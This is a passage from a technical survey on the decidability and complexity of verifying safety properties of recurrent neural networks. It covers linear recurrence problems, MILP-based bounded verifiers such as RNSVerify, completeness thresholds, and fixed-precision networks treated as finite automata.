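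A fixed-precision network whose memory cannot grow can simulate only machines with a tape of limited length, and the number of units it needs grows in proportion to that length. Chung and Siegelmann extend their result to other recurrent networks with an unlimited stack, but they note that a Neural Turing Machine, a network with an external memory bank, is not Turing-complete at fixed precision because the bank has a fixed size. A completeness claim for fixed-precision networks must therefore also assume a fixed memory size.

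### Purely linear networks with a fixed input

Suppose a network has no nonlinear functions at all and its input never changes. Adding a unit that always equals 1 absorbs the constant input and the bias, which leaves

h(t) = W·h(t−1)

y(t) = V·h(t)

With d units, each output from y(d) onwards is a fixed linear combination of the d outputs before it, because a matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem). The outputs therefore form a linear recurrence sequence, whose order is the number of earlier terms that the shortest such rule uses. The Fibonacci numbers, for example, have order 2.

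The output never exceeds c exactly when c − y(t) is at least 0 for every t. This difference is also a linear recurrence sequence, with an order at most one higher than that of y(t). Deciding whether every term of such a sequence is at least 0 is the Positivity Problem. The closely related Skolem Problem is to decide whether some term equals 0, which for a linear network means deciding whether the output ever takes a given exact value. *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) describes the Skolem Problem geometrically, as deciding whether a point ever lands on a given hyperplane when a matrix is applied to it repeatedly.

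When the averaging unit receives only ones, its gap to the limit is a sequence of order 1 that is always positive.

Higher orders are harder because the largest terms can nearly cancel. A linear recurrence sequence is a sum of powers of its characteristic roots, each multiplied by a polynomial in t, and the roots of largest absolute value dominate in the long run. If there is a single dominant root and it is positive, the sequence eventually keeps one sign. A program can compute a point after which the sign stays fixed and check the earlier terms one by one. But if the dominant roots are complex, the sequence oscillates and may repeatedly come close to 0. Smaller terms then determine whether it reaches or crosses 0.

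The Skolem Problem has been open for almost a century. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2026) reports that it is decidable up to order 4, and for any order if there are at most three dominant roots, but that no algorithm is known for order 5. *Skolem Problem for Linear Recurrence Sequences with 4 Dominant Roots* (2025) presents a proof of decidability for every sequence with at most four distinct roots, provided no ratio of two of them is a root of unity.

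*On the Complexity of the Skolem Problem at Low Orders* (2025) shows that a randomised algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time up to order 4. The algorithm can err only when it answers that some term is 0, and the chance of this is small. A verifier that used it to check that the output never equals c would therefore be sound but could occasionally raise a false alarm.

Positivity is at least as hard as the Skolem Problem. If u(t) is a sequence of integers, then u(t)² − 1 is at least 0 for every t exactly when u(t) is never 0. Squaring a sequence of order 5 gives one of order at most 15, and subtracting 1 raises the order to at most 16. An algorithm for Positivity at order 16 would therefore solve the Skolem Problem at order 5. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) uses a reduction from Skolem to Positivity for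 the wider class of recurrences whose coefficients may change with t, and reports that decidability is open there as well.

Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell proved in 2014 that Positivity is decidable up to order 5, and up to order 9 if the sequence has no repeated roots. They also showed that an algorithm for order 6 would solve long-standing open problems about how closely fractions can approximate certain numbers.

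*On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (2026) recounts a proof that a weaker question, Ultimate Positivity, is decidable at every order for sequences without repeated roots. The question is whether all sufficiently late terms are at least 0. A "yes" does not prove a network safe, because the output may cross the threshold at an earlier term.

The main recent progress is on the Skolem Problem. For an integer sequence, let H be the largest of its order, coefficients and starting terms, ignoring signs. Luca and colleagues argue that, for large enough H, a sequence with only finitely many zeros should have none beyond position exp(exp(10·H·log H)). If so, a program could stop after checking every position up to that bound.

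The argument relies on an unproved, strengthened form of Cramér's conjecture about gaps between primes. The bound is also far too large to use, with about 10^129 digits for H = 12. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) calls the algorithm impractical and notes that even its correctness depends on the conjecture. A verifier that relied on the algorithm would therefore be guaranteed sound and complete only if the conjecture holds.

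Without assuming any conjecture, Luca and colleagues also construct a set S of positions for which an algorithm can determine whether any given sequence has a zero at a position in S. S contains almost all whole numbers, meaning that the share of the first n whole numbers that belong to S approaches 1 as n grows. So an algorithm can be complete for the claim that a linear network's output never equals c at any length in S, but it would miss a violation whose length lies outside S.

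A linear network with a varying input can be easier to verify than one with a fixed input. Suppose that h(0) = 0 and that a single input ranges between 0 and 1. Then

y(t) = a(0)·x(t) + a(1)·x(t−1) + … + a(t−1)·x(1), where a(k) = V·W^k·U.

The output is largest when the input is 1 wherever the coefficient is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the maximum is the sum of the positive coefficients. For the averaging unit, a(k) = 2^(−(k+1)) and the sum approaches 1. If the coefficients shrink geometrically, a program can compute the limit of this sum to any accuracy and then determine whether the output ever reaches a threshold c, unless c is exactly the limit, as it is in the averaging unit's property.

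### Inputs that choose between matrices

The problem becomes undecidable again if the input determines which matrix the network applies at each step. Bollig proves this using probabilistic finite automata, which have a matrix of transition probabilities for each letter. To read a word, an automaton multiplies a vector of state probabilities by each letter's matrix in turn. The word's score is the probability of ending in a final state.

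The proof starts from a version of Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Two dictionaries translate each letter into a string of bits that begins with 1, and the problem is to decide whether some non-empty word has the same translation in both. For example, if the first dictionary translates a as 1 and b as 110, and the second translates a as 11 and b as 10, then the word ab becomes 1110 in both.

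A two-state automaton can convert a bit string into a number. Reading a bit u changes its probability p of being in the final state to (p + u)/2. Starting from p = 0, the string 1110 gives 7/16, which is 0.0111 in binary, the string in reverse. Every translation begins with 1, so different strings give different numbers.

Let A1 and A2 be the numbers from the two dictionaries. Bollig combines the automata so that a word scores (A1 + 1 − A2)/2, which is 1/2 exactly when the translations agree. For the word a, the numbers are 1/2 and 3/4, so the score is 3/8. Another automaton turns a score r into r·(1 − r), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at r = 1/2. For the word a, this gives 15/64, just below 1/4. A word's final score is therefore at least 1/4 exactly when its translations agree, so whether any such word exists is undecidable.

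An Elman network has a single matrix W, while a probabilistic automaton has one for each letter. To combine these matrices into one, Bollig splits every automaton state into copies that record the last letter read. The matrices for different letters then have their non-zero entries in different places, so their sum can serve as W. The input and bias together add 0 to the units that match the current letter and −1 to the others. Since no probability exceeds 1, ReLU sets the others to 0. ReLU is therefore used only to select the matrix for the current letter. For networks built this way, it is undecidable whether any input word brings the output to its threshold.

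Every hidden value in this network is a probability, so it has no growing counters. As in the stack construction, its memory is in the digits of these values. Word scores that reach 1/4 equal it exactly, but the undecidability result does not depend on such ties. Bollig reports that it is also undecidable whether some word scores strictly more than 1/8.

With only one letter there is only one matrix, so the problem becomes the linear recurrence problem again. Replacing ReLU in the hidden units with a step function, which outputs only 0 or 1, has a stronger effect. With n units, the hidden state then has at most 2^n possible values, and one of Bollig's exercises is to show that the emptiness question is therefore decidable.

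### How few numbers a network must carry

Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon showed in 1994 that two numbers are enough if the network can apply any piecewise-linear map to them at each step. The stack encoding offers a way to see this. Number the machine's states 0, 1, 2 and so on, let s be the current state, and let q and r be the values of the left and right stacks. The two numbers are

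x = 2s + q and y = r.

From x and y one can recover the machine's state, the top of each stack, and whether either stack is empty. Each combination occupies its own rectangle in the plane, some of which shrink to a line segment or a point. Within a rectangle, one machine step is a linear rule plus a constant. Suppose the cell under the head holds 1, and the machine replaces it with b, moves right and enters state s′. The new values are

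x′ = 2s′ + (x − 2s)/4 + (2b + 1)/4 and y′ = 4y − 3.

The rectangles do not touch, so one continuous piecewise-linear map can apply the right rule on each, and a feed-forward ReLU network can compute that map. The machine halts exactly when x enters the halting state's interval.

When the state is a single number, it is an open problem whether an algorithm can decide if one point ever reaches another. The 1994 paper found that piecewise-linear maps of a single variable do not have this universal computing power, but that result does not provide such an algorithm. In 2023, Faraz Ghahremani, Edon Kelmendi and Joël Ouaknine found one for maps with two linear pieces that never send two different points to the same place. They described the general two-piece problem as a long-standing open question.

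Similar loops occur in control systems. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) studies a feed-forward ReLU network that controls a plant, the physical system to be steered. The network reads the plant's state and chooses a control input, and the plant moves to its next state. The network has no memory of its own, but the loop makes the combined system recurrent. The safety question is whether any allowed starting state leads to a forbidden state.

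In the earlier theorem by Akintunde and colleagues, the environment performs the computation. Schilling and Zimmermann instead use a plant that simply adopts the network's output as its new state. That state consists of three integers: the current line of a two-counter program and the values of its counters. No input supplies the run, so the network works out every step itself. For each program line ℓ, it computes

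max(0, max(0, n − ℓ + 1) − 2·max(0, n − ℓ)),

where n is the current line. For integers this is 1 if n = ℓ and 0 otherwise. One small subnetwork per line uses this value either to carry out its instruction or to copy the state unchanged. The output layer adds up the results and subtracts the surplus copies.

This takes six hidden layers, integer weights and a single starting state. One hidden layer is enough if the state has more components. The six hidden layers and the output layer are then placed side by side, and each pass through the loop computes one of them. A separate group of seven units passes a single 1 around in a circle to mark when a full step is complete.

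A verifier can still be refutation-complete for many control systems. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for all plants that a Büchi automaton can describe. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that reads infinite strings, here the binary digits of real numbers. These plants include ones that switch between finitely many linear rules, which can model adaptive cruise control. The search composes the automata for one more pass through the control loop at a time, and it finds every violation even when there are infinitely many starting states. It cannot decide every case, because the class also includes the trivial plant from the undecidability proof.

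The table lists the status of the unbounded safety question under each restriction. Weights are rational and arithmetic is exact unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Restriction | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear update in each layer, ReLU between layers | Undecidable | Alsmann and Lange |
| The same, with precision growing as the logarithm of the input length | Undecidable | Alsmann and Lange |
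| State space model with fixed precision, or with a limit on input length | Decidable | Alsmann and Lange |
| Fixed precision with stacks that can grow | Undecidable | Chung and Siegelmann |
| Step function in the hidden units | Decidable | Bollig |
| Linear, fixed input, output never equals c | Decidable up to order 4, open from order 5 | Luca and colleagues |
| Linear, fixed input, output never exceeds c | Decidable up to order 5, or order 9 without repeated roots; open in general | Ouaknine and Worrell |
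| Input chooses between several matrices | Undecidable | Bollig |
| Piecewise-linear map of two numbers, no input | Undecidable | Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon |
| Piecewise-linear map of one number, no input | Open, but decidable for injective maps with two pieces | Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine |
| ReLU controller without memory, trivial plant, state of three numbers | Undecidable, but every violation can be confirmed | Schilling and Zimmermann |

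## Complete up to a fixed sequence length

A verifier is complete up to a horizon T if, for every network and property in a stated class, it finishes and correctly decides whether any allowed input sequence of at most T steps leads to a forbidden output. The systems described below let the user choose T, who can check 10 steps and then 100.

Some tools check only the output after exactly T steps. A network can exceed a limit at step 3 and be back within it by step 8, so covering every length up to T with such a tool takes T separate queries.

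### Why the question is finite

Copying a recurrent network with n ReLU units T times gives a feed-forward network with n·T hidden ReLU units. Each unit is either on, with input z at least 0 and output z, or off, with z at most 0 and output 0. There are 2^(nT) ways to label the units on or off. For each labelling, the limits on the inputs, the labels and the forbidden outputs form a list of linear inequalities, and linear programming can decide whether it has a solution. A solution for any labelling gives a sequence that violates the property. If no labelling has a solution, the property holds for sequences of length T.

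Solvers for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers, can search the labellings without listing them all. Suppose that z lies between a known negative bound L and a known positive bound U. Then y = max(0, z) exactly when some δ, equal to 0 or 1, satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·δ, y ≤ z − L·(1 − δ).

These inequalities force y = z when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. In the toy network h(t) = max(0, h(t−1) + x(t)) with inputs from −3 to 3, the sum inside the ReLU at step t lies between −3 and 3t, so five steps need only five such δ's.

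The argument assumes exact rational arithmetic. Gurobi, the MILP solver used by both main systems below, works in floating point and by default accepts solutions that break constraints by up to one millionth. For the averaging unit, the highest state is 2^(−T) below 1. This gap is less than one millionth from T = 20 onwards, so the solver can report a violation that does not exist.

### Writing the horizon in unary or binary

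Alsmann and Lange studied how hard it is to decide, given a state space model and a number T, whether some word of at most T letters makes the model output 1. The problem is NP-complete if T is written in unary, as a row of T marks, and in NEXPTIME if T is written in binary. They prove that the binary version is PSPACE-hard for diagonal models, whose matrices may depend on the input. For time-invariant models, they prove only that it is NP-hard.

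A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in time polynomial in the length of the question. For NEXPTIME, the certificate and the checking time can be exponential in that length. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

The way T is written matters because all these classes measure effort against the length of the question. The number 1,000 takes 1,000 marks in unary and ten digits in binary. The word itself is the natural certificate, since one can run the model on it and check the output. The word is at most as long as the question when T is in unary, but when T is in binary, a question whose horizon has 20 binary digits may need a word of a million letters. The notation does not change how long a given verifier takes on a given network. A verifier that builds one copy of the network per step takes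 time proportional to T just to write down its constraints, so the unary result is the more natural one for it.

The NP-hardness proof starts from zero-one integer programming, the problem of deciding whether some columns of an integer matrix, each used at most once, add up to a target vector. Alsmann and Lange build a model whose input letters name the columns. Reading a letter adds its column to a running total and 1 to a counter for that letter. The model outputs 1 if the total equals the target and no counter exceeds 1. Suppose the columns are the single numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target is 9. The model accepts the word "first, third", since 3 + 6 = 9. It rejects "first, first, first", which also adds up to 9 but uses the first column three times. The state update is linear, and only the output network has ReLU units.

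The problem is hard only because T can grow with the model. The models read letters from a finite alphabet, so for any fixed T a verifier can try every word of up to T letters in polynomial time. Real-valued inputs can't be enumerated this way, but a certificate can record whether each unit is on or off, and a program can check it by solving a linear program.

For PSPACE-hardness, Alsmann and Lange use formulas about the positions of a finite word, such as "p until q". Deciding whether any word satisfies such a formula is PSPACE-complete. A satisfiable formula of length m has a satisfying word of at most m·2^m letters, and writing that number takes roughly m + log m binary digits but exponentially many marks in unary. Their model reads the word backwards and computes "p until q" with a unit

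h(t) = p(t)·h(t−1) + q(t),

which is positive exactly when the formula holds at that position. The product of p(t) and h(t−1) requires a matrix that depends on the input, so the proof does not cover time-invariant models.

For ReLU recurrent networks with exact rational arithmetic, the stack construction in the undecidability proof also gives a lower bound for a fixed length T. The network simulates a nondeterministic Turing machine that may choose between two rules at each step, and an input of 0 or 1 makes each choice. The halt unit can reach 1 within T updates exactly when some series of choices makes the machine halt in time. If T is written in binary, the number of steps can be exponential in the length of the question, so the problem is NEXPTIME-hard. It is also in NEXPTIME, because the labels for all T copies are a certificate of exponential length. Therefore, no algorithm can solve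 every instance in time polynomial in the length of the question.

### RNSVerify

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues introduced RNSVerify in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019). They describe it as the first method for verifying recurrent networks or agents based on them. Their agent is a ReLU recurrent network that observes an environment at each step and chooses an action, which changes the environment. RNSVerify unrolls the network, adds linear constraints for the environment and passes the result to the Gurobi solver. It can check that a condition holds after exactly k steps, or that one condition holds until another becomes true within k steps. A theorem states that it returns "true" exactly when the property holds.

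The paper gives two ways of feeding the inputs into the unrolled network. "Input on start" multiplies every input by the input weights in the first layer and copies the results from layer to layer until they are needed. "Input on demand" copies the raw inputs from layer to layer and multiplies each one by the weights when it is needed.

Both definitions need a small correction because the paper applies ReLU in every hidden layer, and a ReLU unit outputs 0 when it should copy a negative number. Given the inputs 1 and −1, the toy network ends at 0, but its unrolling would replace the −1 with 0 and end at 1. The theorem holds if the copying units are linear, or if two ReLU units store each copied value as the difference max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

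In the experiment, a network with 16 hidden units is meant to keep a pendulum upright. The property is that after n steps the pendulum is no more than an angle ε to the left of vertical. For n = 8, solving took between 240 and 693 seconds with input on start and about 0.7 seconds with input on demand. The times did not rise steadily with n, and one query with input on demand took 32 seconds for n = 7. A solver can stop as soon as it finds one violation, but it must rule out every labelling to conclude that the property holds.

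The constraint problem grows quickly with the number of steps. The action at step n depends on all the observations so far, and RNSVerify adds a new unrolling of length n to compute it. Eight steps need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer, plus units that carry inputs until they are needed. From one step to eight, the number of variables rises from 273 to 11,130 with input on start and to 4,970 with input on demand. Both counts follow a cubic curve.

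RNSVerify's completeness also depends on the model of the environment. One of its counterexamples takes the pendulum to an angle of −0.046 radians after three steps, about 0.001 radians past the limit of −π/70. A ReLU network approximates the pendulum's motion, so the verdict is correct for the approximation but does not prove that the pendulum itself would pass the limit.

### The recursive encoding

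*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids the repeated unrolling by creating variables for the hidden state once per step and linking them to those of the previous step. If one step needs m variables, t steps need at most (t + 1)·m, so the encoding grows linearly with the horizon. Hosseini and Lomuscio describe the method as sound and complete for bounded properties but only sound for unbounded ones. In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues extended the method to several agents and a richer language of properties.

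The 2025 version defines the reachable set as a set of pairs, each containing an environment state and the agents' hidden states at the same moment. A verifier that tracked environment states and hidden states separately could combine an environment state from one run with hidden states from another and report a violation that no run produces.

The verifier first tries a cheaper method, bound propagation through time, which computes an interval for each quantity at each step. This is sound but incomplete, as one of their examples shows. Two inputs between 0 and 1 drive the state

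z(t) = max(0, max(0, x2 − x1) − max(0, x1 + x2) + z(t−1)), with z(0) = 0.

The term max(0, x2 − x1) lies between 0 and 1, and max(0, x1 + x2) between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so it lets z rise by 1 at every step and cannot prove that z is at most 2 after three steps. But x1 is not negative, so x2 − x1 never exceeds x1 + x2 and z stays at 0 at every step. The MILP encoding keeps the connection between the two terms and proves the bound.

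The intervals also speed up the exact method. If they show that a unit's input is never negative, or never positive, the verifier can fix that unit's label in advance. Here x1 + x2 is never negative, so max(0, x1 + x2) becomes x1 + x2.

Hosseini and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated lunar lander controlled by two recurrent layers of 32 units. They checked whether the lander's angle stays below a limit at step t, using three different limits. The table gives the range of running times in seconds across the three limits, with a timeout of 10,000 seconds.

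| Steps | RNSVerify | Recursive encoding alone | With intervals and fixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 5.8–6.7 | at most 0.1 |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 8 | timed out | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

The paper claims a speed-up of around an order of magnitude over the recursive encoding alone at larger horizons, but its figures show a factor of 3.5 to 4 at ten steps. The speed-up over RNSVerify is much larger, more than a hundredfold by five steps. Between five and ten steps, the fastest method's running time rises by roughly 50 to 60 per cent with each added step. If that continued, 20 steps would take about 7 to 19 hours. The number of possible labellings still grows exponentially, although the encoding grows linearly.

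As with RNSVerify, the guarantee covers a piecewise-linear approximation of the environment, whose real equations involve trigonometric functions. According to the paper, the framework also accommodates LSTMs, but their sigmoid and tanh functions would need similar approximation, so a completeness claim would cover only the approximated network.

### Later methods

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes the exact set of states that a ReLU recurrent network can reach after t steps when each output becomes the next input. It represents this set as a hybrid zonotope, which is the image under a linear map of variables that satisfy linear equations. Some of these variables range between −1 and 1, while the others equal −1 or 1 and record whether units are on or off. The method can also compute every starting state that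 leads to a given target set, whereas a MILP query normally returns a single counterexample.

The method does not unroll the network, but it still adds a binary variable at each step for every unit whose sign is uncertain. Users can cap the number of these variables to limit computation. If the cap is too low to cover every uncertain unit, the method describes some of them more loosely, replacing the bent line of the ReLU graph with a triangle. A "holds" verdict is then still sound, but the method is no longer complete, even at a fixed horizon.

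*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts from loose linear bounds and splits the ranges of selected hidden units. Splitting a ReLU unit at zero makes its bounds exact on each branch, while splitting a tanh or sigmoid unit only tightens them. The procedure refines only the time steps that appear most important for the property, so it is not guaranteed to settle every query.

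### Sigmoid and tanh

Exact verification is harder with tanh and sigmoid because they involve the exponential function. For example, y = sigmoid(z) means y·(1 + e^(−z)) = 1. Tarski asked whether statements about real numbers remain decidable when they may also use the exponential function, and the question is still open. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verifying networks with a certain set of smooth and piecewise-smooth activation functions, which includes sigmoid and tanh, is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim about exponentials, is true.

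The theorem is about feed-forward networks, but it carries over to recurrent ones at a fixed length. Unrolling turns a recurrent network into a feed-forward one, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also decide verification at every fixed length. Conversely, a recurrent network can compute one layer of an L-layer feed-forward network at each step, so an algorithm that settled every question about outputs after exactly L steps would solve Tarski's problem. It is therefore not known whether fixed-length verification with these functions is decidable.

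Even for a single tanh unit, it can be hard to prove that a verifier will always finish. Let h(t) = tanh(h(t−1) + x(t)), with h(0) = 0 and the inputs 1 and then 0, and ask whether the state stays below a rational number c. A program can compute the state to more and more digits until it can distinguish it from c, but if the two are equal it never finishes. After one step the state is tanh(1), which is irrational by Lindemann's theorem of 1882, so the comparison always ends. After two steps the state is tanh(tanh(1)), which is also irrational if Schanuel's conjecture is true, but there appears to be no proof that doesn't assume the conjecture.

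Approximate answers avoid this obstacle. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* distinguishes verification from computing a network's largest and smallest outputs to within a tolerance, which is NP-complete even with smooth activations. This computation answers a fixed-length query unless the query's limit on the output is within the tolerance of the computed value.

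### Completeness thresholds

A user might hope to verify any ReLU network at every sequence length by checking it only up to some large enough horizon. A horizon K is a completeness threshold for a network and a property if the property holds at every length whenever it holds up to K. Every pair of network and property has such a threshold. If the property fails at some length, the length of the shortest violating sequence is a threshold, and if the property holds at every length, 1 is a threshold.

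The threshold depends on the property as well as the network. For the toy network, the smallest threshold is 6 for "output below 16" and 1,000 for "output below 3,000". For the averaging unit with a limit of 1 − 2^(−k), the smallest threshold is k, so it grows without bound as the limit approaches 1. At a limit of exactly 1, the property holds and the smallest threshold drops to 1.

No program can compute, for every ReLU network with rational weights, a threshold K such that a property that holds up to length K holds at all lengths. If one could, a verifier could compute K and check the property up to K, which would decide the halting problem. No program can always compute an overestimate either, because any length above a threshold is also a threshold. A formula such as 2^(2^s), where s is the number of bits in the description of the network and property, is therefore too small for some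 networks.

Even small networks can have very large thresholds. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved that 47,176,870 is the most steps a Turing machine with five states and two symbols can take before halting when it starts on an empty tape. The stack construction turns a machine that takes this many steps into a network with fewer than a thousand units, whose halt unit stays at 0 for more than 47 million updates and then reaches 1.

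Chen and colleagues use the same idea for language models. They prove that no computable function of a network's size bounds the length of its highest-weighted string, even for consistent networks, whose string weights add up to 1. In their construction, a network that simulates a halting machine is consistent, and its highest-weighted string is longer than the machine's running time. The network's size grows in proportion to the machine's number of states, but the longest running time of a halting machine with n states grows faster than any computable function of n.

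This does not conflict with their algorithm that decides, for every consistent network, whether any string has a weight above c. A decidable problem normally has a computable time limit, because one can run the algorithm on every instance of a given size and record the longest time. That is impossible here, because consistency is undecidable and the algorithm may never finish on an inconsistent network. If the string's length cannot exceed a given polynomial in the network's size, the best-string problem is NP-complete for consistent networks. Chen and colleagues also show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the best weight arbitrarily closely.

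A verifier can still recognise in some cases that its horizon is long enough. For agents with recurrent networks, Hosseini and colleagues compute the exact set of states reachable after each number of steps and apply two tests:

- If every state reachable after t steps was already reachable earlier, no later step can lead anywhere new.
- If the property holds for every state that the system could reach in t steps from anywhere in its state space, only the first t steps need checking.

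In a cart-pole task, where the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart, the first test succeeded after two steps for a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units. The query took 11.7 seconds.

Neither test ever succeeds for the averaging unit. After t steps its reachable set is the interval from 0 to 1 − 2^(−t), so every step adds new states and the first test fails. If the unit may start anywhere between 0 and 1, it can start at 1 and stay there, so the second test also fails at every t. The reachable set can keep growing only because there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1. With a fixed number of bits, the first test must eventually succeed.

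## Fixed-precision networks as finite-state machines

If each of a network's d hidden units is stored in b bits, the network has at most 2^(bd) hidden states. Each input moves it from one of these states to another, so it is a finite automaton whatever its weights and activation functions. The unbounded safety property then holds exactly when no path through a finite graph leads to a forbidden output, and a program can check this for sequences of every length. Both b and d have to stay fixed, because the problem becomes undecidable again if the precision grows with the input length or the network gains memory as it runs.

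### An exhaustive search

The simplest method lists every state that the network can reach:

1. Start the list with h(0).
2. Take an unprocessed state from the list and compute the next state for every allowed input.
3. If one of these next states has a forbidden output, return "violated" and the inputs that led there. Otherwise add to the list any state that is not on it yet.
4. Go back to step 2, or return "holds" if no unprocessed state remains.

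The program never processes a state twice, so it runs step 2 at most 2^(bd) times. If each input consists of m numbers of c bits, the whole search takes at most 2^(bd + cm) network updates. The search always ends with the correct verdict, so it is complete in the decision sense. When it returns "holds", the list is an inductive invariant, so another program can confirm the verdict by going through the list once, without relying on the search.

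A shortest violation cannot visit the same state twice, because cutting out the inputs between the two visits would give a shorter violation. If the starting state is safe, a shortest violation of length t therefore passes through t + 1 different states, so t is at most 2^(bd) − 1. This bound is a completeness threshold that a program can compute from the size of the network. In general, no program can compute such a threshold for networks that use exact rational arithmetic.

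The same search can check properties that involve outputs at several time steps, such as "the alarm never sounds twice in a row". A small automaton with m states can detect the forbidden pattern in the outputs. The search then runs over pairs of a network state and an automaton state, and there are at most m·2^(bd) such pairs.

### Keeping one state in memory

The list can grow to 2^(bd) entries, but a program that could guess would need to store only the current state and a step counter, each of which takes bd bits. At each step, it would guess an input, update the state and add 1 to the counter. If a violation exists, some series of guesses finds one before the counter reaches 2^(bd), so the program can stop at that limit.

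Real computers do not guess, but Walter Savitch showed in 1970 how to remove the guessing by using modestly more memory. To check whether the network can get from state s to state t within 2^k steps, the program tries every state as a midpoint. For each midpoint, it checks whether the network can get from s to the midpoint and from the midpoint to t, each within 2^(k−1) steps. It runs these two checks one after the other, using the same memory for both. After bd halvings only single steps remain, and the program checks those by trying each input. Each of the bd levels stores a few states of bd bits, so the total memory is proportional to (bd)².

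This recursion saves memory but can take far more time than exhaustive search. For 20 one-bit units, it can take about 2^420 single-step checks, whereas exhaustive search visits at most 2^20 states and can record which ones it has reached in 128 kilobytes. Savitch's method is therefore impractical, but it shows that the problem is in PSPACE.

### How hard the problem is

Alsmann and Lange apply this reasoning to state space models. A model with L layers of d units has a state of L·d·b bits, and they show that if it accepts any word, it accepts a word of at most 2^(2Ldb) letters. Their proof uses two positions where both the hidden states and the layers' inputs match. The bound can be lowered to 2^(Ldb) because it is enough for the hidden states to match, since they and the remaining letters determine the rest of the run.

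The guessing program then puts the problem in PSPACE if b is a constant or is written in unary. If b is written in binary, it can be exponential in the length of the question. A single state may then need exponential memory, which raises the bound to EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

For the lower bound they reuse their reduction from formulas such as "p until q", in which the model has one or two layers for each part of the formula. They newly show that six-bit numbers are enough for a formula of any length. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of units, and choosing a shorter number format cannot remove it.

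One detail of the proof depends on the arithmetic, although Alsmann and Lange describe their results as independent of it. The unit for "p until q" computes h(t) = p(t)·h(t−1) + q(t). If p and q hold at every position, its state takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on. The construction caps the layer's output but not this state. This causes no error if numbers that are too large are set to the largest representable value. If they wrap around, a six-bit integer returns to 0 within 64 letters and the model wrongly evaluates the formula as false. Replacing the factor p(t) with max(0, p(t) − q(t)) keeps the state at 0 or 1, so the theorem still holds.

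For time-invariant models, which this reduction does not cover, Alsmann and Lange prove only NP-hardness and leave the exact complexity open. An ordinary ReLU recurrent network does not have this gap, because it can simulate any Turing machine that stays within n tape cells:

- One group of units has a unit for each cell and each possible content of that cell, where the content includes the machine's state if the head is there. The unit is 1 if the cell has that content and 0 otherwise.
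- Another group has a unit for each cell and each combination of contents u, v, w of the cell and its two neighbours. It computes max(0, u + v + w − 2), which is 1 only if all three are present.
- A cell's next content depends only on these three contents, so the next update adds up the combination units that lead to each new content.

The two groups alternate, the network needs no input, and every number in the calculation lies between −2 and 3, which fits in three bits. Deciding whether a Turing machine accepts within a given number of tape cells, where that number is written in unary, is PSPACE-complete, so the safety question for such networks is too.

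If the bit width is given in binary, it can be exponential in the length of the problem description. A stack of n bits takes 2n binary digits, so a fixed-point unit of that width can hold a stack of exponential height without rounding. The two-stack network from the undecidability proof can then simulate any machine that uses exponential memory.

| Bit width | Diagonal state space model | Time-invariant state space model | ReLU recurrent network |
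|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, at least 6 | PSPACE-complete | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Given in unary | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Given in binary | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE-complete |

Fixing the precision simplifies verification much less for feed-forward networks than for recurrent ones. Verifying feed-forward networks is NP-complete over the real numbers, and *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) finds that quantisation, the use of short number formats, does not make it easier. For graph neural networks, which compute on the nodes and edges of a graph, *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) finds that verification under quantisation is in the same complexity class as for recurrent networks.

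### The averaging unit under rounding

The averaging unit, h(t) = (h(t−1) + x(t))/2 with h(0) = 0, is small enough to search by hand if its state and input take only the values 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Suppose the hardware computes each average exactly and then rounds it to this grid. Five states and five inputs give 25 transitions. The average is already on the grid in 13 of them and halfway between two grid values in the other 12, where the rounding rule determines the next state.

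| State | Next states for inputs 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1, rounding halves up | The same, rounding down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 | 0, 1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 3/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 |
| 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 1 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 1 |

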